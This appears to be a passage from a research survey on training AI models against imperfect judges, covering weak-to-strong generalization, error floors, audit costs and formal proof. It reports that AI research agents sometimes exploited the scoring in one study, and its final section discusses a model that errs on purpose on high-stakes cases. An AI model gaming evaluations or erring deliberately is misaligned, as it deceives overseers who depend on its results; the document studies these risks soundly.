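People with help were more accurate than the model, so they did more than accept its answers. The last level of critique lowered their accuracy in all three cases, but only by one to three questions out of 64, which could be chance. One likely reason it didn't help is that the models were poor at this kind of criticism, so another layer of it may have given people little new information. On mathematics, the larger model was right 63.3% of the time when it answered directly and 64.1% when it reviewed critiques.

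### Training the judge with worked solutions

In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) taught a judge to notice more flaws. A model that can't find the flaw in a plausible solution can often find it when it also sees a correct one. They therefore used two copies of the same model as teacher and student. The teacher saw the correct solution and wrote a verdict with an explanation. They trained the student to produce similar verdicts and explanations without seeing the correct solution, and also rewarded it when its verdict matched the ground truth.

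They tested this judge on mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time on its first attempt. Qwen3-8B wrote a solution and revised it until the judge accepted it or 20 rounds had passed. The table gives its final accuracy on the problems it had solved at least occasionally before.

| Judge | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, no special training | 20.6% |
| 8 billion parameters, trained | 27.4% |
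| 4 billion parameters, trained | 26.4% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, trained | 21.7% |

A trained judge half the size of the model was therefore almost as useful as one of equal size. Rewarding the judge only for correct verdicts helped slightly, so learning to locate and explain errors seems to have mattered more. With an untrained judge, scores rose over the rounds while accuracy stayed about the same. This happened much less with the trained judge.

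Wu and Raghunathan then used the judge's feedback to train the model that wrote the solutions. They started with a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. After training with feedback, its first-attempt accuracy on the same group of problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, even without the judge. Ordinary training for the same number of additional steps brought no gain.

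This result doesn't show that the judge's verdicts would have been good enough as a reward. During this stage the judge only gave advice, and the model earned a reward if its final answer matched the known one. A missed error could waste a round of revision, but training never rewarded the model for it. Ground truth entered the process through the teacher's worked solutions, the judge's reward and the model's reward. In another version, the model criticised its own work and never saw a worked solution, but it still earned rewards only for correct answers. After 20 rounds it reached 39.4% across all the problems, compared with 43.3% with the trained judge.

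Wu and Raghunathan also kept the judge fixed while training the model, and ran this stage only once. They propose alternating between training the judge and training the model, so that each new judge learns from a better model's mistakes, which are harder to catch.

### Can the judge keep up?

Alternating changes the mathematics of the error floor. If a new judge takes over in each round, the rule for repeated filtering becomes

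probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × a₁ × a₂ × … × a_t

where a₁ is the rate at which the first judge accepts the answer, a₂ the rate for the second, and so on. A wrong answer now has to get past every judge in the series. Take the judge that always accepts ten of the forty wrong answers and accepts correct ones 90% of the time. After three rounds with that judge, the error rate is 18.6%. If an improved judge then accepts those ten answers only 10% of the time, one more round reduces the error rate to 2.5%.

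Training can still reduce the model's error rate when the judge improves more slowly than the errors become harder to see. Suppose the judge's errors are random and that, even with assistance, β grows by 30% per round, starting from 0.25, while s stays at 0.90. The model's error rate still falls from 40% to 15.6%, 6.3%, 3.0%, 1.9% and 1.5%. After these five rounds, β exceeds s and further training does harm. Assistance that slowed the growth of β would allow more useful rounds, and if β stopped growing below s, the error rate would keep falling towards zero.

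Blind spots are harder to correct because the improved judge has to reject wrong answers that all earlier judges accepted, and it has to do so soon enough. In the formula, correct answers never disappear completely, so even a late judge could reverse the damage, but in practice correct answers may by then be too rare for the new judge to evaluate any.

The new judge also seems unlikely to learn to reject those answers if its only assistant is the model itself. Training has rewarded the model for giving them, so it may well approve them when it helps judge. The new judge needs information that the old one lacked. In McAleese and colleagues' experiment, that information came from inserted bugs, and in Wu and Raghunathan's, it came from worked solutions. Their judges later found errors in work they had not seen in training, so developers don't need ground truth for every question. But what the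 judge learns from problems people can solve must still carry over to problems that only the model can solve.

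## Can a strong model avoid learning the errors of a weak teacher?

A strong model can avoid many of a weak teacher's errors if it already has most of the knowledge the task requires and the errors don't follow a pattern it can easily learn. It tends to copy errors that do, and longer training can make it copy more of them.

Amplification tries to improve the judge, whereas weak-to-strong training leaves the weak model unchanged and relies on what the strong model learned earlier. The weak model also acts as a teacher instead of judging the strong model's answers. The strong model, called the student, learns from the teacher's own answers, which serve as labels.

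### How much of the gap a student recovers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, mistakes included.
3. Train a much larger pretrained model on those labels.
4. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

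They summarise the result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

where the ceiling is the accuracy from step 4. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of 20 points, so the PGR is 60%. The student's error rate q is then 28%. Since 20% would remain even with perfect labels, the teacher's mistakes account for the other eight points.

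Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 text classification benchmarks | Over 20% with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap, by rewarding confidence |
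| Chess puzzles | From near zero for wide gaps to over 40% for narrow ones | Higher with students of intermediate size as stepping stones |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | 30–40%, by first training on the answers without labels and stopping at the best moment |

The weak result in the last row matters most for training against a judge, because that row tests reward models. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike takes it as some evidence that ordinary human feedback will stop working well once models are better than the people who rate them. He adds that this is an argument by analogy, not a proof, because people differ from small models. Burns and colleagues measured only the reward models' accuracy and did not train anything against them.

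### Which errors the student copies

On a task with two possible answers, a student can err by copying a wrong label or by departing from a correct one. Suppose the teacher labels 60 of 100 examples correctly, and the student agrees with 54 of the correct labels and 22 of the 40 wrong ones. The student is right on those 54 examples and on the 18 where it rejects a wrong label, for a total of 72. Of its 28 errors, 22 are copied from the teacher. It agrees with the teacher on 76 examples, more than the 60 the teacher labelled correctly. Burns and colleagues also found that agreement exceeded the teacher's accuracy on all their tasks. But larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to memorise them.

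A student can copy a teacher's error only if it can predict when the teacher will make it. If a teacher mislabeled a random quarter of the examples, the student could not tell which quarter, and its best guess for every new example would still be the correct label. With enough data, these errors would not limit the student's accuracy. But if the teacher mislabeled every sarcastic review, the student could learn to do the same. Burns and colleagues found in an initial experiment that students did better when the teacher's errors were harder to imitate.

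With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the student would reproduce all the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, and the PGR would be zero. Real training runs are short, but the student can start copying errors early. When the gap between teacher and student was wide, the reward models' accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 5 points for reward models and 15 for text classification, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

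The confidence reward in the table is meant to keep the student from copying the teacher's errors, without using correct labels. It encourages the student to make confident predictions even when they contradict the teacher's. It helped mainly by reducing the number of teacher mistakes that students copied. It made results slightly worse for small students, probably because their own predictions were less reliable.

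Goel and colleagues offer a related explanation for how a student that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time. The two models have learned different things, and training combines some of what each has learned.

### Two theorems about the gain

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) proves that a student can correct its teacher's wrong labels when similar examples have correct ones. In the paper's example, the teacher is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. A favourable review that mentions a "horrible" crime in the plot gets the wrong label, but a paraphrase that calls the film "incredible" gets the right one. A student that treats paraphrases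 alike can't fit both labels, and if it learns the wrong one, it also gets correctly labelled reviews wrong.

The theorem makes four assumptions, which apply to each class of examples separately:

- The teacher mislabels fewer than half of the examples.
- The student gives most examples the same label as their neighbours, which here are paraphrases.
- The student fits the teacher's labels reasonably well.
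- Correctly labelled examples have enough neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. If a large enough group contains a share x of the correctly labelled examples, its neighbours must include more than E·x of the wrongly labelled ones, where E is called the expansion.

For a student that always treats neighbours alike, the bound is

q ≤ D + q_w × (1 − 1.5E)

where q_w is the teacher's error rate and D is the share of labels with which the student disagrees. With q_w = 20%, D = 20% and E = 0.8, the student's error rate is at most 16%. The bound is cautious, since a perfect student would also disagree with exactly 20% of the labels. When D equals q_w, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if E is above two thirds.

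On IMDb film reviews, Lang and colleagues estimated the expansion at 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. They trained the student, a simple classifier on top of a pretrained text model, five times. The teacher mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews, and the student got at most 4% wrong. For positive reviews, the teacher's error rate was 33% and the student's was as high as 35%. The student therefore corrected the teacher's errors on negative reviews but copied them on positive ones, where expansion was lower, as the theorem would suggest.

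Another of their theorems covers examples the teacher left unlabelled. If these have enough neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled examples, then for the same idealised student

q on unlabelled examples ≤ (D − E × q_w) / (E × (1 − 2q_w))

With the numbers above, this is 8.3%. In the experiment, the student's worst error rates on unlabelled reviews were 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, much better than guessing. A student that only counts words would not get these results. It could match every label by looking for "horrible" and "incredible", and would then have no basis for classifying the other reviews.

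Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider numerical predictions and measure error as the average squared distance from the truth. They prove that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement

where the disagreement is the average squared distance between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.03, the student's error is at most 0.07. The proof assumes that the true function is among those the student could learn, that the student finds the best possible fit to the labels, and that its possible functions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This last condition holds if developers train only the final linear layer of a network.

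The proof is geometric. The student ends at the point in its set closest to the teacher, and the truth is also in that set. The lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth therefore meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of those two lines add up to at most the squared distance from the teacher to the truth.

If the student can learn any linear combination of its features, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the inequality becomes an equality. The teacher's error of 0.10 then splits into 0.03 that the student can't represent and 0.07 that it can. The 0.07 is the error floor. Training another student of the same kind on this student's labels would not lower it, because the new student could fit all the labels, leaving no disagreement.

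Disagreement between student and teacher raises the bound on the student's error in Lang and colleagues' formula but lowers it in Charikar and colleagues'. This is because Charikar and colleagues count only the disagreement left after the best possible fit, which consists of errors the student could not learn. Lang and colleagues' formula also covers students that disagree because they were trained badly.

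Charikar and colleagues also prove a version with extra error terms for limited data and for students that can only approximate the truth. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. Developers can measure how much the student and teacher disagree without ground truth, but they need the teacher's true error to work out the student's.

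### Stopping before the copy is complete

A student flexible enough to fit every label from its teacher would end up agreeing with the teacher completely, and so would be no better. It can still outperform the teacher if training stops early. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* for simple two-layer networks in which only the top layer is trained. The student had no pretraining, and its only advantage over the teacher was its size.

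In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) work out how the gain depends on when training stops. A very wide student learns broad patterns before fine detail. The teacher is too small to get everything right, and many of its errors are fine detail for the student. The student therefore avoids most of these errors if training stops once it has learned the broad pattern, but it reproduces the teacher exactly if training continues indefinitely.

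Even if training stops at the best time, the student's error cannot fall below the square of the teacher's, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. A teacher with an error of 0.10 can therefore train a student to 0.01 at best. The student can come within a constant factor of this limit when the target is made of patterns of equal complexity. It may fall further short when the target mixes simple and complicated patterns, because each pattern has its own best stopping time. The formulas rest on an approximation that simulations support but nobody has fully proved for these networks. The best stopping time depends on the target's complexity and the teacher's error, which developers would not know without ground truth.

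Other work finds similar effects in different models. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows that in linear regression, limiting the student or stopping its training early filters out some of the teacher's noise. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) extends proofs of weak-to-strong gains to convolutional networks, which are often used for images. But in the framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a student trained on biased labels does not converge on the truth however many labels it gets. The paper also reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

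### Better labels, longer chains and automated researchers

If developers can tell which of the teacher's labels are correct, they can train on those alone. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a teacher's internal activations whether its answer was right. The network learned from one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, then selected labels on other sets. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of general-knowledge questions.

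| | OLMo2: 1B teacher, 13B student | Qwen3: 0.6B teacher, 14B student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Student trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Student trained on the most trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Both students performed almost exactly as well when trained on the selected labels as when trained on correct ones. However, the selection worked much less well when the task changed form, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Developers would therefore need correct answers to similar questions, and it is unclear how similar these must be when the real questions are too hard for people to answer.

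Results are mixed for chains in which each student teaches a larger one. With selected labels, Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that gains built up along the chain. Burns and colleagues had earlier found that chains helped in chess, but only slightly in text classification and not at all for reward models. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found a small loss in on-policy distillation, where the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each part of them. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 77.7% when it learned directly from a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and 76.8% at the end of a chain. Reinforcement learning on the student itself beat every version with a weak teacher. A chain can help only if a later student doesn't learn errors that an earlier one copied, which seems less likely when all the students come from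 the same family.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported on in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents search for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter one. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning known methods for predicting which chat answers people prefer, and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% on the same task within five days, for about $18,000. The 97% figure overstates their progress, because they could have their attempts scored against the correct labels as often as they liked, and they sometimes exploited the scoring.

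The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems. Another worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where the student's untrained guesses were worse. The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 that estimated where the teacher tended to err, then combined the teacher's labels with the student's own predictions. It raised the score by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They attribute this to the weak signal in that model's predictions and suspect they could have elicited a stronger one. These methods seem to depend heavily on how well the student can already identify the right answer.

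### Copying labels and optimising verdicts

A student that fits a weak teacher's labels ends, at worst, with roughly the teacher's error rate. If the teacher always gets the same 10% of questions wrong, copying those mistakes lowers the student's accuracy by at most about ten points. A weak judge's blind spot can do much more harm, because repeated filtering can let a rare mistake displace the correct answers. Labels are safer in this respect because the teacher sets them before the student answers, so the student cannot gain by finding new ways to mislead the teacher.

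The same property holds back a student that is already better than its teacher. If the student's error rate is 10% and the teacher's is 30%, fitting the teacher's labels completely would raise the student's error rate to 30%. A judge that answers no better than this teacher might still recognise correct answers it could not have produced, and training against that judge could reduce the student's error rate below 10%.

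Developers can also use weak labels as an answer key in reinforcement learning. *SwS* (2025) had a weaker model supply the answers to new mathematics problems and found that the student still improved. Before training, the researchers removed problems on which the student almost never matched the key. This also removed many wrong labels, because the student seldom made the same mistake as the teacher and so rarely matched them. Filtering out errors this way depends on the two models making different mistakes. When Zhu and Kang filled an answer key with the model's own mistakes, training reinforced those mistakes.

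Repeated labelling can in theory remove the floor on the model's error rate. *Escaping Collapse* (2025) analyses a loop in which a weak labeller repeatedly answers the questions the model still gets wrong. If the labeller gets at least 10% of the remaining questions right each round, and the model learns and retains those answers, an error rate of 40% falls below 1% after 36 rounds. But if the labeller always gets certain questions wrong, eventually only those remain, and it can no longer get 10% right.

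Training a reward model on weak labels and then training another model against it combines two risks. The reward model can fail to penalize errors it copied from its teacher, and training against it can then make those errors more common. Burns and colleagues left testing this to later work.

### Does the student already know the task?

Burns and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to these experiments. The student's pretraining data includes many examples of people answering similar questions well, so the weak labels may do little more than indicate which task to perform. Nobody has written examples of superhuman work, so the knowledge it requires may be harder to bring out of a model.

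The figures for general-knowledge questions support this objection. Before any training, the larger OLMo2 and Qwen3 models had closed about 80% of the gap between their teachers' accuracy and the ceiling. A high PGR on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the labels taught the student much. Burns and colleagues similarly found that showing their largest models five examples often worked about as well as training them on correct labels.

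A student can outperform its teacher without having seen good answers beforehand. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach models that had learned from pictures without any labels, and the students did much better than AlexNet. Medvedev and colleagues' result goes further, because their student, a simple network, had no pretraining at all. Neither result shows that weak labels can bring out superhuman skills. The image models may already have learned to separate the kinds of object that the labels name, and the simple network improves by leaving out the teacher's errors, not by drawing on knowledge of its own.

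Other work also suggests that a student's earlier training affects what it learns. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a student that learns the easy features of a task from its teacher and uses its broader pretraining to learn hard features that the teacher cannot capture. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied reinforcement learning with little data, noisy rewards or rewards that don't rely on known answers. Models generalised better if their reasoning steps already supported their answers before this training. Llama3.2-3B-Base failed in all three settings until the researchers gave it more pretraining on the subject and trained it on worked reasoning.

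The errors of human teachers may also be easier for a large model to copy than those of small models. Its pretraining data contain many human mistakes, which it learns to predict, but pretraining does little to teach it how a small model errs. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, but this trend could reverse if the teachers were people. One test Burns and colleagues propose is to have third-grade children supervise the strongest models on tasks where adults know the right answers.

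## How can a hidden error floor be measured and lowered?

Developers can measure a hidden error floor by having experts check a random sample of the answers the judge accepted. To lower it, they need information the judge lacks, which can come from correct answers to questions it gets wrong, a second judge with different weaknesses, or a formal proof.

### Why the judge's own verdicts are not enough

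The judge in the running example accepts 64% of the model's answers. This figure fits an error rate of 40% with s = 0.90 and β = 0.25. It also fits an error rate of 36% with a perfect judge, or one of 70% with a judge that accepts every correct answer and almost half of the wrong ones. The acceptance rate A is a single number that depends on three unknown ones:

A = (1 − q)s + qβ = s − qJ

Developers who have measured s and β against the ground truth can solve this for q, which gives q = (s − A)/J. In this example, q = (0.90 − 0.64)/0.65 = 0.40. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also uses the judge's two rates in its estimate, and allows them to differ between kinds of answer.

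But training changes the rates. With the judge that accepts a fixed quarter of the wrong answers, the acceptance rate after one round is 91.6%. The old values of s and β then give an error rate of −2.4%, which developers would probably read as zero. The true error rate is 15.6%. Rajput and colleagues saw a similar difference between the judge's estimate and the answer key.

### What an audit costs

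Suppose experts check n randomly chosen answers and find no errors. If the true error rate were q, the probability of this result would be (1 − q)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper confidence bound of roughly 3/n.

| Answers checked, with no errors found | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single error among the 150 answers would raise the bound from 2.0% to 3.1%. The number of checks needed grows quickly for low error rates. If each check took 50 minutes, about the median time that McAleese and colleagues' reviewers spent on a program, 3,000 checks would take 2,500 hours.

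A sample of accepted answers shows how many errors enter the training data, and a sample of all answers shows q. β is harder to measure because it requires wrong answers, and a good model gives few. At an error rate of 2%, a random sample of 150 answers contains about three wrong ones.

The bound also assumes that the experts make no mistakes. If they overlook 30% of errors, finding none in 150 answers is consistent with an error rate of up to 2.8%. If they always overlook the same errors as the judge, a larger sample won't reveal those errors. The result applies only to the model and questions sampled, so developers need a new audit after further training.

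### Can the judge do part of the audit?

A judge is much cheaper than an expert, so developers might combine a few expert checks with many of the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge accepts 92% of 10,000 answers. Experts check a random 200 of the 10,000, and their acceptance rate is five percentage points lower than the judge's on the same 200. Subtracting this difference from 92% gives an estimated accuracy of 87%. The estimate is unbiased, but the 200 expert checks limit the precision of the five-point correction, however many more verdicts the judge gives.

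Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove how much any unbiased method of this kind can gain when experts check a random sample. The judge's verdicts can multiply the effective number of expert checks by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ² = q(1 − q)J² / (A(1 − A))

and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the ground truth. For the judge in the running example, ρ² is 0.44, so 100 expert checks are worth at most 179. For the strong model in the earlier comparison (q = 0.10, s = 0.90, β = 0.55), they are worth only 110.

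Their main theorem covers judges that are right at least half the time but no more often than the model. For these judges, ρ² is at most one half, so they can save at most half of the expert checks. An example with 100 answers, five of them wrong, shows why. Because the judge is right no more often than the model, it must also make at least five mistakes. At best, it rejects all five wrong answers and five correct ones. Half of the ten rejected answers are then wrong, and only an expert can tell which. With this judge, 100 expert checks are as informative as 190 without it. The gain is smaller if the judge also accepts some of the wrong answers.

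Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could multiply the value of expert checks by up to four.

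The checks are necessary even when a judge has a high rate of agreement with experts. A judge that is right on 85% of answers can overstate one model's accuracy by 15 points and understate another's by 15, so it can reliably rank only models that are more than 30 points apart. It can even rank a worse model above a better one. For example, if the judge uses its own answers as the answer key, the better model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong.

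*Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that, when developers have a fixed budget of noisy labels for choosing between two models, they do better to label many examples once each than to take majority votes on fewer examples.

### Correcting for random errors

If developers know s and β, they can adjust the training signal. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces each verdict, 1 or 0, with

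corrected score = (verdict − β) / J

In the running example, an accepted answer gets +1.15 and a rejected one −0.38. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect judge. In the earlier calculation with a penalty of λ = 0.2, this would lower the remaining error rate from 2.5% to 0.4%. But dividing by J also magnifies chance variation, and the method does worse when developers overestimate the judge's error rates.

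The forward correction needs only s. It gives accepted answers a weight of 1 − s and rejected ones −s, or +0.1 and −0.9 in the example. These weights average zero for correct answers and −J for wrong ones, so on average training pushes the model away from wrong answers but not away from correct ones. Cai and colleagues estimated s during training by sending some rejected answers to a small judge model. Both corrections have to bypass GRPO's usual rescaling of scores within each group, which would cancel the backward correction completely.

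With a rule-based judge for mathematics, the forward correction raised the average accuracy of each of four models across six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The gains are modest, but the correction addresses the main error of such judges, which is rejecting correct answers.

Neither correction removes a blind spot. If the judge accepts a particular answer with probability a, that answer's average corrected score is (a − β)/J under the backward correction, and its average weight is a − s under the forward correction. Both increase with a, so the answer the judge accepts most often still gets the most reward. A wrong answer the judge always accepts averages 1.15 under the backward correction, while correct answers average 1.

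Cai and colleagues did find that the corrections helped with one kind of patterned error. Their simulated judge rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats but 45% in unusual ones. Training without correction lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. But only the rejections depended on format. The judge accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, so the model couldn't get more of them accepted by changing format. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when wrong answer keys contained the model's own mistakes, as in Zhu and Kang's experiments, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

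### Where to spend expert labels

Correct answers from experts can remove systematic errors from the training signal, but they directly fix it only on the questions the experts answer, so the choice of questions matters. Suppose the signal is wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions and the developers can afford 200 expert answers. If they choose the questions at random, they will correct about 40 of the errors. If they choose questions flagged by a warning sign that is right half the time, they will correct about 100.

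The survey *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which models provided their own training signal. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted specific problems, but not when they chose problems at random. Another study in the survey sampled 16 programs per task to predict which weak test suites would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. Targeting seems more efficient than using ground truth at fixed intervals. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, that approach prevented the worst collapse only when it supplied ground truth at every second training step.

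Targeting expert checks at suspicious cases works only if something distinguishes those cases. If every model makes the same error confidently, neither model doubt nor disagreement between judges will lead experts to it. A random sample can find such errors, though it may take many checks. Random sampling is also the simplest way to get an unbiased estimate of the error rate, because choosing suspicious cases makes errors look more common than they are. Developers therefore need some random checks even if they spend most of the budget on targeted ones.

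### Many weak labels or a few good ones

Money spent on correct labels can't be spent on cheaper, less accurate ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this trade-off on two-option classification tasks. They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label, produced by a 0.5-billion-parameter model, at $0.10. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. The table gives the best accuracy at each budget.

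| Budget | Accuracy | Best share of weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Weak labels are the better buy at first because there are ten times as many of them and most are right. Once the model has learned from them, more weak labels add little, and correct labels become worth their cost. At $257, the best mixture spends about half of the money on each kind. Using the model's uncertainty to choose which examples get correct labels raised accuracy at that budget from 77% to 79%, a difference within the noise.

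The price of the weak labels did not change this pattern much, but model size did. Larger models needed fewer correct labels, and GPT-4o mini reached 92% on MMLU with ten. This suggests that training mostly drew out knowledge the models already had.

The experiment supports buying correct labels to lower an error floor once weak labels stop helping. It provides no evidence about very low floors, because Mallen and Belrose did not use benchmarks reliable enough to measure accuracy above 99%. Removing the last few errors might take many correct labels to settle unusual cases, or only a few if the model already understands the task well.

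### Repairing a judge or adding another

Developers can also retrain the judge on its known failures. *Checking the Checkers* reports such a repair in the study by Li, Wu and Liu, where half the runs on one set of mathematics problems had collapsed. The researchers searched for inputs that the judge wrongly accepted and retrained it to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of wrong acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen on two datasets recurred.

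Retraining removes errors that someone has found, and perhaps similar ones. A new search still found inputs that the repaired judges wrongly accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. The failures in this study were also unusually easy to label, because most of the accepted outputs were empty. Experts would have to identify subtle mistakes in long arguments before the judge could learn from them.

A panel of judges can remove errors that its members don't share. Suppose two judges each always accept ten of the forty wrong answers and independently accept correct answers 90% of the time. If the developers keep only answers that both accept, they keep 81% of the correct ones. If the two blind spots share four answers, the error rate after one round of filtering is 4/(4 + 48.6), or 7.6%, compared with 15.6% for one judge, though the panel still misses those four errors. If the blind spots are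 identical, the error rate is 17.1%, because the second judge removes only correct answers.

Statistical methods that allow for correlated errors have had mixed results. In one study in the survey, they beat majority voting on most benchmarks. In another, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Neither study trained a model on the panel's verdicts.

### What formal proof leaves unchecked

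A proof checker has very different weaknesses as a judge. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so β is zero for invalid proofs unless the checker has a bug. Lean may reject many arguments that mathematicians would accept, but in filtered retraining this mostly makes the process slower.

However, Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, and that statement may not match what people meant. A theorem about all numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 5 is true whatever it claims about them, because no such numbers exist. *Checking the Checkers* audited five collections of formal problems and reported 4,833 defects, including statements that were true only because nothing met their conditions and others that nobody could prove. The researchers confirmed 398 of the defects by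 machine.

The same difficulty arises when a model translates ordinary mathematics into Lean. In one system covered by the survey, a model's most common answer earned a reward only if it passed a proof check. Training this way worked about as well as training with the true answers, with average scores of 35.40 and 35.56 in one comparison. Yet 15.5% of the answers that passed the check were wrong, presumably because of faulty translations. If the model being trained writes both the statement and the proof, training can favour mistranslations that are easy to prove. People can prevent this by settling the statements in advance, which is usually less work than checking whole proofs.

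Formal proof now matters for research mathematics as well as for training. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of results and hundreds of open questions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Mathematicians checking those results can concentrate on whether the formal statement and its definitions match the claim, but for the rest they have to check the argument itself. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of the unformalised results could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. For an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical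 computer science*, OpenAI helped to formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

The number of problems attempted also matters. The model worked on about 4,000, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. As a hypothetical example, if the model solved 400 of the 4,000 problems and the selection kept 90% of the correct solutions and 2% of the wrong ones, it would keep 360 correct results and 72 wrong ones. One in six of the kept results would be wrong, despite the very low β.

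The actual error rate is unknown. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. These corrections can't be used to estimate the error rate, because nobody had checked a random sample and most of the manuscripts had received little scrutiny. If experts checked 59 randomly chosen unformalised proofs and found no mistakes, they could bound the error rate among such proofs at about 5%. That would be a substantial project because correctness is hard to establish without expert review, as OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes of an earlier set of research problems.

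## How low must the error floor be, and what if the model errs on purpose?

A fairly high error floor can be acceptable if people can repair individual mistakes before they do much harm. If one mistake can do irreversible harm, a low average error rate is not enough, because the remaining errors may fall on the cases that matter most. A model that errs on purpose could choose those cases, and it might err too rarely for training to correct the behavior.

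### When a low average is enough

Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters little. What matters is the model's average behaviour over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain. A model that drafts replies to customers might qualify. A new kind of complaint may lead to a week of bad replies, but that does little harm, and the developers can train the model on those cases.

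Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, Christiano expects the total loss, compared with a model that does what people want, to stay within a constant factor of

ρ × k × √T

A hundred times as many decisions then bring only ten times the loss. The proof covers simpler models than neural networks, for which he gives only informal reasons. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, add a term for a model that still gets a share ε of decisions wrong after training:

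ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε × T

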